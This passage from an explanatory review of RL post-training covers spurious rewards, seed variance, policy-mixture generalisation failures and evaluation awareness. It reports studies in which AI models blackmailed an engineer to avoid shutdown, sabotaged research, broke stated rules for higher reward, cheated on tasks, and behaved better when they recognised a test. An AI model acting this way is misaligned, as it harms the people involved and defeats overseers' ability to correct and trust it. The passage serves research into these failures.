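Mao and colleagues call a model's potential to improve under a given kind of training its *reachability*. Current accuracy is a poor guide to reachability. Two versions of OLMo both started at 3.5% accuracy, but when they trained on correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

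The instruction in the prompt also matters. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. Neither set of prompts contained a problem to solve, so training could not have strengthened correct solutions to the training questions.

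It is still unclear what training on random rewards strengthened. Mao and colleagues accept that it may be something superficial, such as choosing each word more reliably. Another possibility is better use of the requested answer format, since a checker can only credit an answer it can find. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the method of extracting answers changed scores by up to 10 points.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that random rewards can help when the prompts are narrow and the model already tends to answer them correctly. They found that random rewards on varied prompts made the model's outputs more random and weakened its abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 maths questions or 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats, so the two conditions differed in the number of prompts as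 well as their variety.

None of these explanations accounts for every result. The gains on new arithmetic problems rule out leaked answers as the only cause, and the comparison on identical responses rules out response quality as the only cause. Researchers still dispute whether clipping contributes. A few runs can't settle that, because runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results.

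### Judging a reward by the score it produces

A higher score shows that training moved the policy towards answers that the benchmark accepts, but not that the reward identified those answers. A developer who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a broken checker that returned random results could have seen accuracy rise by 21 points and concluded that the checker worked.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training the same model on rewards assigned by coin flip as a standard control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards beat coin flips by only 7.7 points on MATH-500. For the OLMo2 version from the end of web-text training, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points on the synthetic problems, while random rewards added 4.3. The OLMo2 comparison is much better evidence that the policy learned from the content of the reward.

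Testing other model families can also reveal the problem. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need very little supervision. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single question. Both worked on Qwen models about as well as correct rewards did, but often produced no gain on other models. Researchers who tested them only on Qwen could easily have credited the reward with habits Qwen learned in pretraining.

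Policies trained with correct and random rewards can learn different things even when their scores are close. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and then gradually less as its answers in words improved, whereas with random rewards it kept writing code. The two policies could score similarly on MATH-500 and still perform differently on questions where code doesn't help.

The control also needs several runs, with the results averaged over all of them. Coin flips contain no information about which answers are correct, but a researcher who picks the best of 16 coin-flip runs by test score is using the correct answers to make that choice.

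## The same training run repeated with new random seeds

Chance affects training even when the reward is accurate. Researchers measure this effect by repeating a run with a new random seed and changing nothing else. People who trained simulated robots learned early that the effect can be large.

### Ten runs that differed only in their seed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2017) trained the simulated running robot HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If the groups had been labeled as two different algorithms, readers would have concluded that one was better.

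Such a result is less surprising if one can choose the split. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of those splits will show a difference at the 5% significance level by chance. But researchers were also drawing conclusions from very few runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

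*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) plots ten runs of one test task with the same settings and different seeds. Seven worked and three failed. The task was to balance a pendulum upright by choosing how much torque to apply, which is about as easy as such tasks get because the reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical. Alex Irpan, who worked at Google Brain, had expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six. His code had bugs, and when a run failed he couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug, a bad setting or an unlucky seed.

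Irpan's theory is that the feedback between policy and data compounds early luck, good or bad. In his example, HalfCheetah learned to move on its back. His best guess is that random movements first made the robot fall forward, which got more reward than standing still, so it began to fall forward every time. It then found that a strong push produced a backflip and slightly more reward. Once it was always landing on its back, learning to wriggle forward from there was easier than learning to get up and run. The two equally good answers in the random-reward example diverged in a similar way, but here the policy settled on the worse option.

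Different seeds can also produce policies that seem equally competent but have different habits. Irpan describes an experiment by Lanctot and colleagues in which pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other, with five seeds. Within a pair, the agents moved towards each other and fired. When the researchers matched a player from one run with an opponent from another, this behaviour broke down. Each agent had apparently learned to play against its training partner rather than against opponents in general.

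Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable, but the result may still depend on luck. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs on a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced networks with identical parameters. With different seeds, the final return had a standard deviation of about 7% of its average. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that, as well as reproducing a result, researchers measure how much it varies between seeds and make sure their conclusions don't depend on a single hidden seed.

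### Keeping the best run

Some researchers looked for a lucky seed. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included a search for the best seed. Henderson and colleagues also found that it was not uncommon for papers to report only their top few runs.

Suppose a method's scores vary normally from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the best of three runs scores 3.4 points above the method's true average, the best of five scores 4.7 points above, and the best of ten scores 6.2 points above. A researcher who compares the best of five runs of a new method with the average of an old one will tend to find an improvement of almost 5 points, even if the two methods are identical.

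*Let's Play Again* (2019) treats this as a case of the multiple comparisons problem, in which the chance of a false discovery grows with the number of things checked. If each of ten runs has a 5% chance of looking like a real improvement, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Researchers can easily make this mistake without realising it, because the run they report really did get that score.

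Choosing the best run makes sense for a developer who needs one good model and isn't trying to compare methods. But the winning run's score will usually be too high, because the run probably had some luck with the particular test questions. The developer needs fresh questions to measure how good the model is. Choosing by score also can't favour a quality that the test doesn't measure. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents that had forgotten the signal earned the full return, so picking the run with the highest return would not have found an agent that could cope with ice.

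### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026) used SFT to teach language models to reason in Greek, and learned late in the project how much the seed mattered. When accuracy didn't improve, they blamed the training data and built five more datasets over several weeks. They then trained one version of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with different seeds.

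The seed determined the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small set of extra weights that SFT adjusted. The training data, settings and 1,000 test questions stayed the same, and the model always chose its most probable next token during the test, so any difference in score had to come from training. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 points. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between recipes that the researchers had been trying to explain, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

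The usual margin of error for such a test, ±3.4 points here, accounts only for which questions happened to be included. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that the variation between training runs was about twice as large. A paper that reports one run with the usual margin therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

A short calculation shows what this means for comparing two recipes. Suppose one is truly better by 3 points, and the scores of each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

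4 · √(2/n)

With three runs of each recipe, this is about 3.3 points, more than the difference itself. The worse recipe would come out ahead about 18% of the time, and with only one run of each it would do so about 30% of the time. Researchers commonly look for a difference of at least two standard errors. For a 3-point difference to be that large, they need

n ≥ 2 · (2 · 4 / 3)² ≈ 14.2

or 15 runs of each recipe.

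Even 15 runs aren't really enough, because the measured difference will vary around 3 points and fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a stricter formula that gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference Δ when the standard deviation is σ:

n ≥ 2 · ( (1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ )²

In the example, this requires 38 runs of each recipe. In their own project, detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. They did not have the budget for either.

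These calculations also assume a known standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For a 3-point difference to meet the two-standard-error rule, each recipe would need 5 runs if the standard deviation were 2.3 points and almost 700 if it were 27.7.

These runs may not follow a normal distribution anyway. Two scored about 76 and one collapsed, which looks more like an occasional failure than variation around an average. But one failure in three runs is compatible with any failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

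### Which results held across seeds

In 41% of its answers, the low-scoring Greek run left out the final line that the test asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs, so its low score does not necessarily mean it had become worse at reasoning. It also scored about 20 points lower on logic questions, which accounts for nearly all of the drop if the test's three kinds of question count equally.

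In the logic questions, the model has to label a statement as true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think that the seed affected which label the model gave by default. With a different seed, one model correctly labelled 17.3% of true statements instead of 84.7%, while its results for the other two labels stayed the same.

In these three runs, the seed affected accuracy much more than it affected some other aspects of behaviour. All three reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

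Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a behavioural measure that was much less stable. They trained Qwen3-8B to write out its reasoning and then decide whether an assistant should join a group conversation or stay silent. They repeated only the GRPO stage, three times for each of two rewards, with the same starting model and settings. One reward was given for correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

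To measure this dependence, they cut the model's reasoning off halfway and counted how many decisions changed. They then replaced the reasoning with neutral filler and counted again. If the content of the reasoning matters, filler should change more decisions than cutting the reasoning off halfway does. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Reward | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
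|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

For the model before GRPO, the difference was +12.6. A researcher with only the second run with each reward would have concluded that the bonus worked very well, and one with only the third would have concluded that it backfired. The averages differ by only about one standard error.

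Mendi and Bent tested each run separately, and all six results were statistically significant, including the two in the first row with opposite signs. Those tests assess whether one trained model would show the same effect on other conversations. They can't establish that the reward would produce the effect again, because for that question each training run is a single observation. Testing one model on thousands more conversations would make that model's figure more precise but wouldn't add a second observation.

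The main results were steady across seeds in two other experiments. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming problems and varied how demanding the reward was. The loosest reward they repeated used only tests with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, so a slow program could pass, while the strictest used all the tests. They ran reinforcement learning with three seeds for each reward, always starting from the same SFT model.

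With a 32-billion-parameter model, success rates on a separate benchmark were 61.7% for the loosest reward and 61.6% for the strictest, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 points. The rewards did change how the models failed. On hard problems, models trained with the loosest reward exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for the strictest. That difference is about nine standard errors, so three runs were enough to detect it. Although the calculation for a 3-point difference called for 15 runs, an effect that is large compared with the variation between runs can be clear after a few.

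In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to look up information before answering questions. They compared three training methods, running each with five seeds and keeping the other settings the same. Their method averaged 42.8% correct over seven benchmarks and an older reinforcement learning method averaged 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their method beat the older one with every seed. A third method, which used supervised fine-tuning on examples built with a much larger model, averaged 42.9%, and its scores varied only slightly less between seeds.

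Results are probably consistent across seeds when training determines them directly. The Greek SFT examples demonstrated reasoning in Greek, so every run learned it. Mendi and Bent's first reward gave no credit for using the reasoning, and dependence on it was positive in some runs and negative in others. With the bonus it stayed positive, though three runs are weak evidence of that. Mendi and Bent don't report task scores for each seed, so their experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning makes task scores reliable and leaves other behaviour to chance. SFT doesn't always leave other behaviour to chance, since every Greek run learned to reason in Greek.

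The programming results are also consistent with this. Under the strictest reward, a wrong program and a slow one both earn nothing, so the reward doesn't control the mix of failures. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for the success rate and 3.3 points for the share of attempts that failed with a wrong answer or a crash.

Part of that contrast may come from the tests. Zheng and colleagues measured the types of failure on only 123 hard problems, and small tests make results look less steady. Ma and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.5 points on their six benchmarks with more than 2,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 on the one with 125 questions, where each question is worth 0.8 points. A measure can also look steady because it has reached its maximum, as the share of Greek reasoning had. The length of the reasoning had room to vary, so its small range is better evidence of steadiness.

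The starting model probably helps as well. Irpan had suggested using reinforcement learning only to fine-tune a policy that already works reasonably well, as RLHF does. Such a policy depends less on finding good examples by luck than one that starts from random weights. The spreads in the programming and search experiments are too small for any run to have failed outright, as the three pendulum runs did.

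### When a full rerun is too expensive

One run of the 32-billion-parameter programming model took 256 Nvidia H100 processors about 44 hours, or some 11,000 processor-hours. Fifteen runs for each of two recipes would take about 340,000 processor-hours. These figures cover only the last stage of training for a model much smaller than the largest ones, so developers of leading models can seldom afford to repeat a full training run even once.

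Researchers can repeat the last stage alone, as Zheng and colleagues and Mendi and Bent did. This measures how much results vary by chance in that stage but leaves out variation from earlier stages, which can matter more. For reward models, a new pretraining seed changed the choice between summaries more often than a new fine-tuning seed did.

Another option is to repeat the experiment with a smaller model. Zheng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three seeds per reward and found the same trade-off between slow programs and wrong ones. Its success rate varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points. The small model already showed the trade-off on medium problems, while the large one showed it only on hard problems, so a developer can't assume that both models will behave alike on the same questions.

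Researchers can also pool runs they have already completed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos pooled 15 of the many models they had trained with different data and recipes to study the effect of a second phase of training. The models differed in other ways too, so an effect that was clear despite that variation was unlikely to come from one lucky seed. They found a difference of 6.9 points (p = 0.0008), the only effect on accuracy from the whole project that they still trust. The same difference between a single pair of runs would have been weak evidence, since it is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds.

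Comparing checkpoints from one run is a poor substitute for repeating the run with new seeds. The checkpoints all reflect the same chance events early in training, so they can behave very similarly even if a new seed would have produced a different policy.

### Errors that recur in every run

A new seed changes the random choices in a run, but the reward, the training data and the test stay the same. If one of these is flawed, every run may go wrong in the same way, and the results will look reliable. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin with seed after seed when it was moved, because the training levels had always placed it at the end.

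The slow programs are a similar case. Under the loosest reward, about 17% of attempts exceeded the limits with every seed (standard deviation 1.3 points). Someone who trained and tested on the same small inputs would have seen these programs pass each time, and running more seeds would only have made them more confident. Zheng and colleagues found the problem by running the programs on larger inputs.

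A faulty test can produce equally consistent results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 12 fine-tuned models with the original on commonsense questions, and all 12 did worse, with a deficit of 3.0 points. The test had failed to measure a skill the models still had, although the result looked like a clear case of a model forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. When the researchers asked the same questions again but restricted the form of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

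## Language models that behave well only on the tasks they were trained on

New seeds also can't reveal a problem that comes from training on too few kinds of task. The CoinRun agents had this problem with game levels, and a language model can have it with questions it is able to answer. To show how, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a model two policies and then let reinforcement learning select between them.

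### Alice and Bob

The researchers used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, and multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions under the two labels were identical.

They then wrote answers for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. Every answer opens with the character's name, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]", which shows which policy the model is following. After SFT on 1,500 such answers, covering all four combinations of character and label, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. When the researchers began an answer with one of the names, the model followed that character's rule.

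The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A. They rewarded correct answers regardless of which name the model used. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. The model now called itself Alice almost every time. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model called itself Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to zero.

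The model could still answer the questions it refused under label B. It scored 63% on the same questions under label A, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. It refused them under label B because Alice refuses them. A developer who tested the model on new questions with label A would have seen only an improvement.

Accuracy under label A should have roughly doubled when the share of answers from Alice doubled, but it did not. The researchers trace the discrepancy to their accuracy test, in which the model always chose its most probable next token. This turns a slight preference for one name into a certainty. In preliminary runs where the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy did double, from 30% to 60%.

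Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and changed one part of the design at a time. In one version, the characters gave the next letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Another had no labels, so the model had to tell science questions from reading-comprehension questions by their content. In a third, the policies had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

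| Version | Accuracy on the kind of task used in training | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original design | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Wrong letters instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two kinds of question instead of labels | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
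| Two languages instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The 27-billion-parameter model failed as completely as the smallest one, so using a larger model did not prevent the failure here. In the language version, the reward depended only on the final answer under label B, where the policy that reasoned in Chinese gave the answers. Training nevertheless raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%. OpenAI's Nerdy reward may have similarly spread creature words to answers where that reward never applied.

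### Why training selects one policy

The researchers describe the model after SFT as a mixture of N fixed policies:

π(y|x) = w₁ · π₁(y|x) + w₂ · π₂(y|x) + … + w_N · π_N(y|x)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each comes from an adjustable score ηᵢ through wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(η) over all the policies. Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training tasks, and R the average reward of the whole mixture. If training changes only the scores, and follows the policy gradient in very small steps, then

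dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

A policy's score therefore rises if the policy earns more than the mixture's average, and falls if it earns less. By Proposition 2.1 in the paper, if the policies don't all earn the same reward, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one goes to zero in the long run. And if several policies tie for the best reward, any that starts with more weight than another keeps gaining weight relative to it.

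The proof replaces each score with vᵢ = e^(−ηᵢ), which is small when the policy's weight is large. Since wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ · Z), the formula above becomes dvᵢ/dt = −(rᵢ − R)/Z. Subtracting one policy's equation from another's gives

d(vⱼ − vᵢ)/dt = (rᵢ − rⱼ)/Z

If policies i and j both earn the best reward, the right-hand side is zero, so vⱼ − vᵢ stays at some constant c. This constant is positive if i started with more weight. The ratio of their weights is

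wᵢ/wⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ = 1 + c/vᵢ

As long as worse policies still have some weight, the best reward is above the average, so vᵢ keeps falling and the ratio keeps growing. If j earns less than i, the difference vⱼ − vᵢ grows instead. Most of the proof shows that this difference grows without limit, which drives the weight of policy j to zero.

Suppose three policies start with 30%, 20% and 50% of the weight. The first two always earn a reward of 1 and the third always earns 0. By the time the third is down to 1%, the first has about 82% and the second about 17%, although both always earned the same reward.

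Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading policy eventually ends up with all the weight. In their idealised model it does. The right-hand sides of the formula for dηᵢ/dt add up to zero over all the policies, so the sum of the scores never changes. The scores of the worse policies fall without limit, so the highest score among the best policies must rise without limit, and that policy's v goes to zero. The v of any rival that started with less weight stays at least c higher, so the rival's share goes to zero.

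Here the starting weights determine the outcome without any sampling noise, whereas with random rewards, lucky draws determined which of two equally good answers a policy settled on. The effect of the starting weights depends on the training algorithm. The paper shows that with the natural policy gradient, the ratio between equally rewarded policies stays constant, so the first two policies in the example would end up at about 60% and 40%.

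### More labels, and labels that change over time

Training on several kinds of task can still produce a model that behaves well only on those tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues tested this with six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, each of which answers under a different set of three labels and refuses under the others. They trained on A, D and F, and the share of the one policy that answers under all three rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy reached about 60% under the trained labels and fell to zero under B, C and E. The other 19 policies each answer under at least one of B, C and E, but their share fell because each refuses under at least one trained label.

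Developers could also keep retraining a model on recent tasks from real use. To test this, the researchers labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. After SFT, the model mostly followed the 2024 policy (78%). Training on 2025 questions moved it to the 2025 policy (81%), and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy (96%). Each round corrected the model's behaviour on questions from the year it trained on, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

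The zero for 2027 followed largely from the setup, since none of the three policies answered 2027 questions. In the first round, the reward couldn't favour either the 2025 or the 2026 policy, because both answer 2025 questions. A developer would have preferred the 2026 policy, which also worked for 2026. But the 2025 policy had been three times as common in the SFT data, and it ended up with at least four times the share of the 2026 policy. We would expect this from Proposition 2.1, though the ratio changed too little to be strong evidence for it.

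The researchers had a more worrying possibility in mind, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training to avoid being changed and pursues other aims when it concludes that it is in real use. Training might then only make the model better at telling which tasks belong to training. The models in their experiments showed the same outward behavior, but they didn't need any plan or intention to produce it.

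### What an artificial example can establish

The experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve performance on the tasks used in training while destroying it on others that need the same knowledge. This can happen in every run, even when the reward is correct. The experiments don't establish how often it happens in ordinary training.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is artificial. Most of the experiments used easy questions, explicit labels and policies whose outputs include their own names. The researchers removed these features one at a time but found it hard to remove them all at once. Even with the two-language version, SFT produced a clean mixture only after several attempts. Their proposition also treats the policies as fixed, whereas real training can change both how a policy behaves and how often the model follows it.

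The biggest difference from practice is that SFT deliberately taught the model to refuse, which also made the failure predictable. Before any reinforcement learning, one could begin an answer with "I am Alice" under label B and see the model refuse. Nobody knows which policies an ordinary model contains or how to elicit them.

### Chat training that didn't cover agents

Anthropic found a gap of this kind that no one had created on purpose. Its researchers had written fictional scenarios in which a model works as an agent, acting on its own through tools such as email, and can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In the best-known scenario, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes did so.

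*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for the behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Other training, such as training to improve Claude's abilities, might have encouraged it. Or the safety training might have left a gap, in which case the model would fall back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction.

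When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for helpful and harmless behaviour was ordinary RLHF on chats, with no tool use. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but the good behaviour didn't carry over when the models worked as agents. Anthropic thinks the lack of tool use in the training data is largely to blame. Testing the models on more chats would have given it little reason to suspect the problem.

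In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Training the model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before the usual fine-tuning improved its behaviour, as one would expect if it was relying on such stories.

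The evidence against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if the rewards were at fault. However, those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they can't rule out that training on coding or other skills had contributed.

In the Alice and Bob case, training on label A made the model worse under label B, whereas Anthropic's explanation requires only that chat training left the model's behaviour as an agent mostly unchanged.

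### Training on the test

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios like the ones that exposed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

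| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the model resisting a temptation very like those in the test. Selecting the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

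To get responses that gave better reasons, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. Reusing answers without their original system prompt is also one way goblins could have spread through OpenAI's models, though here the researchers did it deliberately.

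In the advice data, the user has the dilemma, and Claude only talks it through, without using any tools. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. Quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

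Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on Anthropic's broader automated audits, which the researchers had kept separate. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. Released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on those dilemmas.

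The blackmail scenarios were informative about Claude 4 because its training contained nothing like them. Once developers train a model on close copies of such scenarios, a good score no longer shows that it would behave well on unfamiliar tasks. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

Other remedies also worked in scenarios that their training data didn't resemble. Documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and in a separate set of runs the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks made reinforcement learning reduce misbehaviour slightly faster, even though the tools were never useful. The researchers don't fully understand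 why some of these methods work, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward.

### When the reward favours breaking a rule

An agent can learn unsafe behaviour from its reward as well as from gaps in coverage. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks that it could complete within stated rules but that gave a higher reward if it broke them. In one task, the model could get more real work done by making more calls to an outside service than its instructions allowed. Training on this reward increased both the useful work and the violations. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, yet the trained model broke the rules for higher reward in 97.9% of attempts on a task of this kind.

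Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. On 32 new tasks in which the evidence changed along the way, the model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the one trained without it. Both models did all of the work, so a test that measured only that would have scored them equally.

This is encouraging, but a program could check every rule in these tasks, and the new tasks were built by the same general method. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports less favourable results. In its experiments, models learned by imitating either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper proposes that this happens because what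 counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so examples from a few tasks may not be enough to learn it.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a test unlike anything in training is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. The Alice and Bob model could tell from a label which situation it was in. Models have become good at recognising real tests even without a label, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

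Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The exact figures depend on the choice of transcripts, because all the models they compared rated conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models. The figures also show only what models can do when asked, not whether they think about being tested when no one asks.

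Some models say without prompting that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. That model had trained on artificial dilemmas, which may also have taught it to recognize them. Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan argued in October 2025 that training on alignment tests seemed to be the cause. It can't be the only cause, since OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded while undergoing reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities. OpenAI notes that such reasoning is harmless in itself, but that a model would need it to get around monitoring.

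To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can weaken that recognition inside the model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that represents being tested, misbehaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. So its good scores came partly, but not entirely, from recognising the test. Anthropic also found a moderate increase in misbehaviour in a later model, and a much smaller effect when it suppressed random directions, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

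A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice describes them as very tentative.

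If a model gets better at detecting tests during training, a fix for its misbehavior can look more effective than it is. OpenAI trained o3 to reason about written rules against scheming before acting, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that the model might also have become better at detecting the tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

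*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a test, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a new model because of this doubt.

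Recognising a test can even make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of the coding agent Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

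How often the models followed the warnings depended on how they interpreted the test's purpose. They followed them in 61.3% of attempts where they identified the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% where they interpreted the test as being about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as such an instruction. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. But the result means that developers can't simply assume test scores are too favourable and mark them down.

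Hsu and Arnesen could measure this gap because they had records of real use. Before a release, developers have to simulate that use, for example by replaying real conversations with simulated tool responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can let a model detect the simulation, and that a simulation realistic enough for one generation of models may be detectable by the next.

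## Cases in which RLHF carried over to new inputs

Policies trained with RLHF often do well on inputs unlike those in their training data. In an early example, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and that it sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could also do these tasks but needed more careful prompting. So the skills probably came from pretraining, while the habit of following instructions came from fine-tuning and carried over.

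Labellers who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original labellers did. But the evidence on code and languages was informal. InstructGPT had also gone through both SFT and RLHF, so we can't tell from these results which stage was responsible for the generalization.

### New kinds of text and instructions

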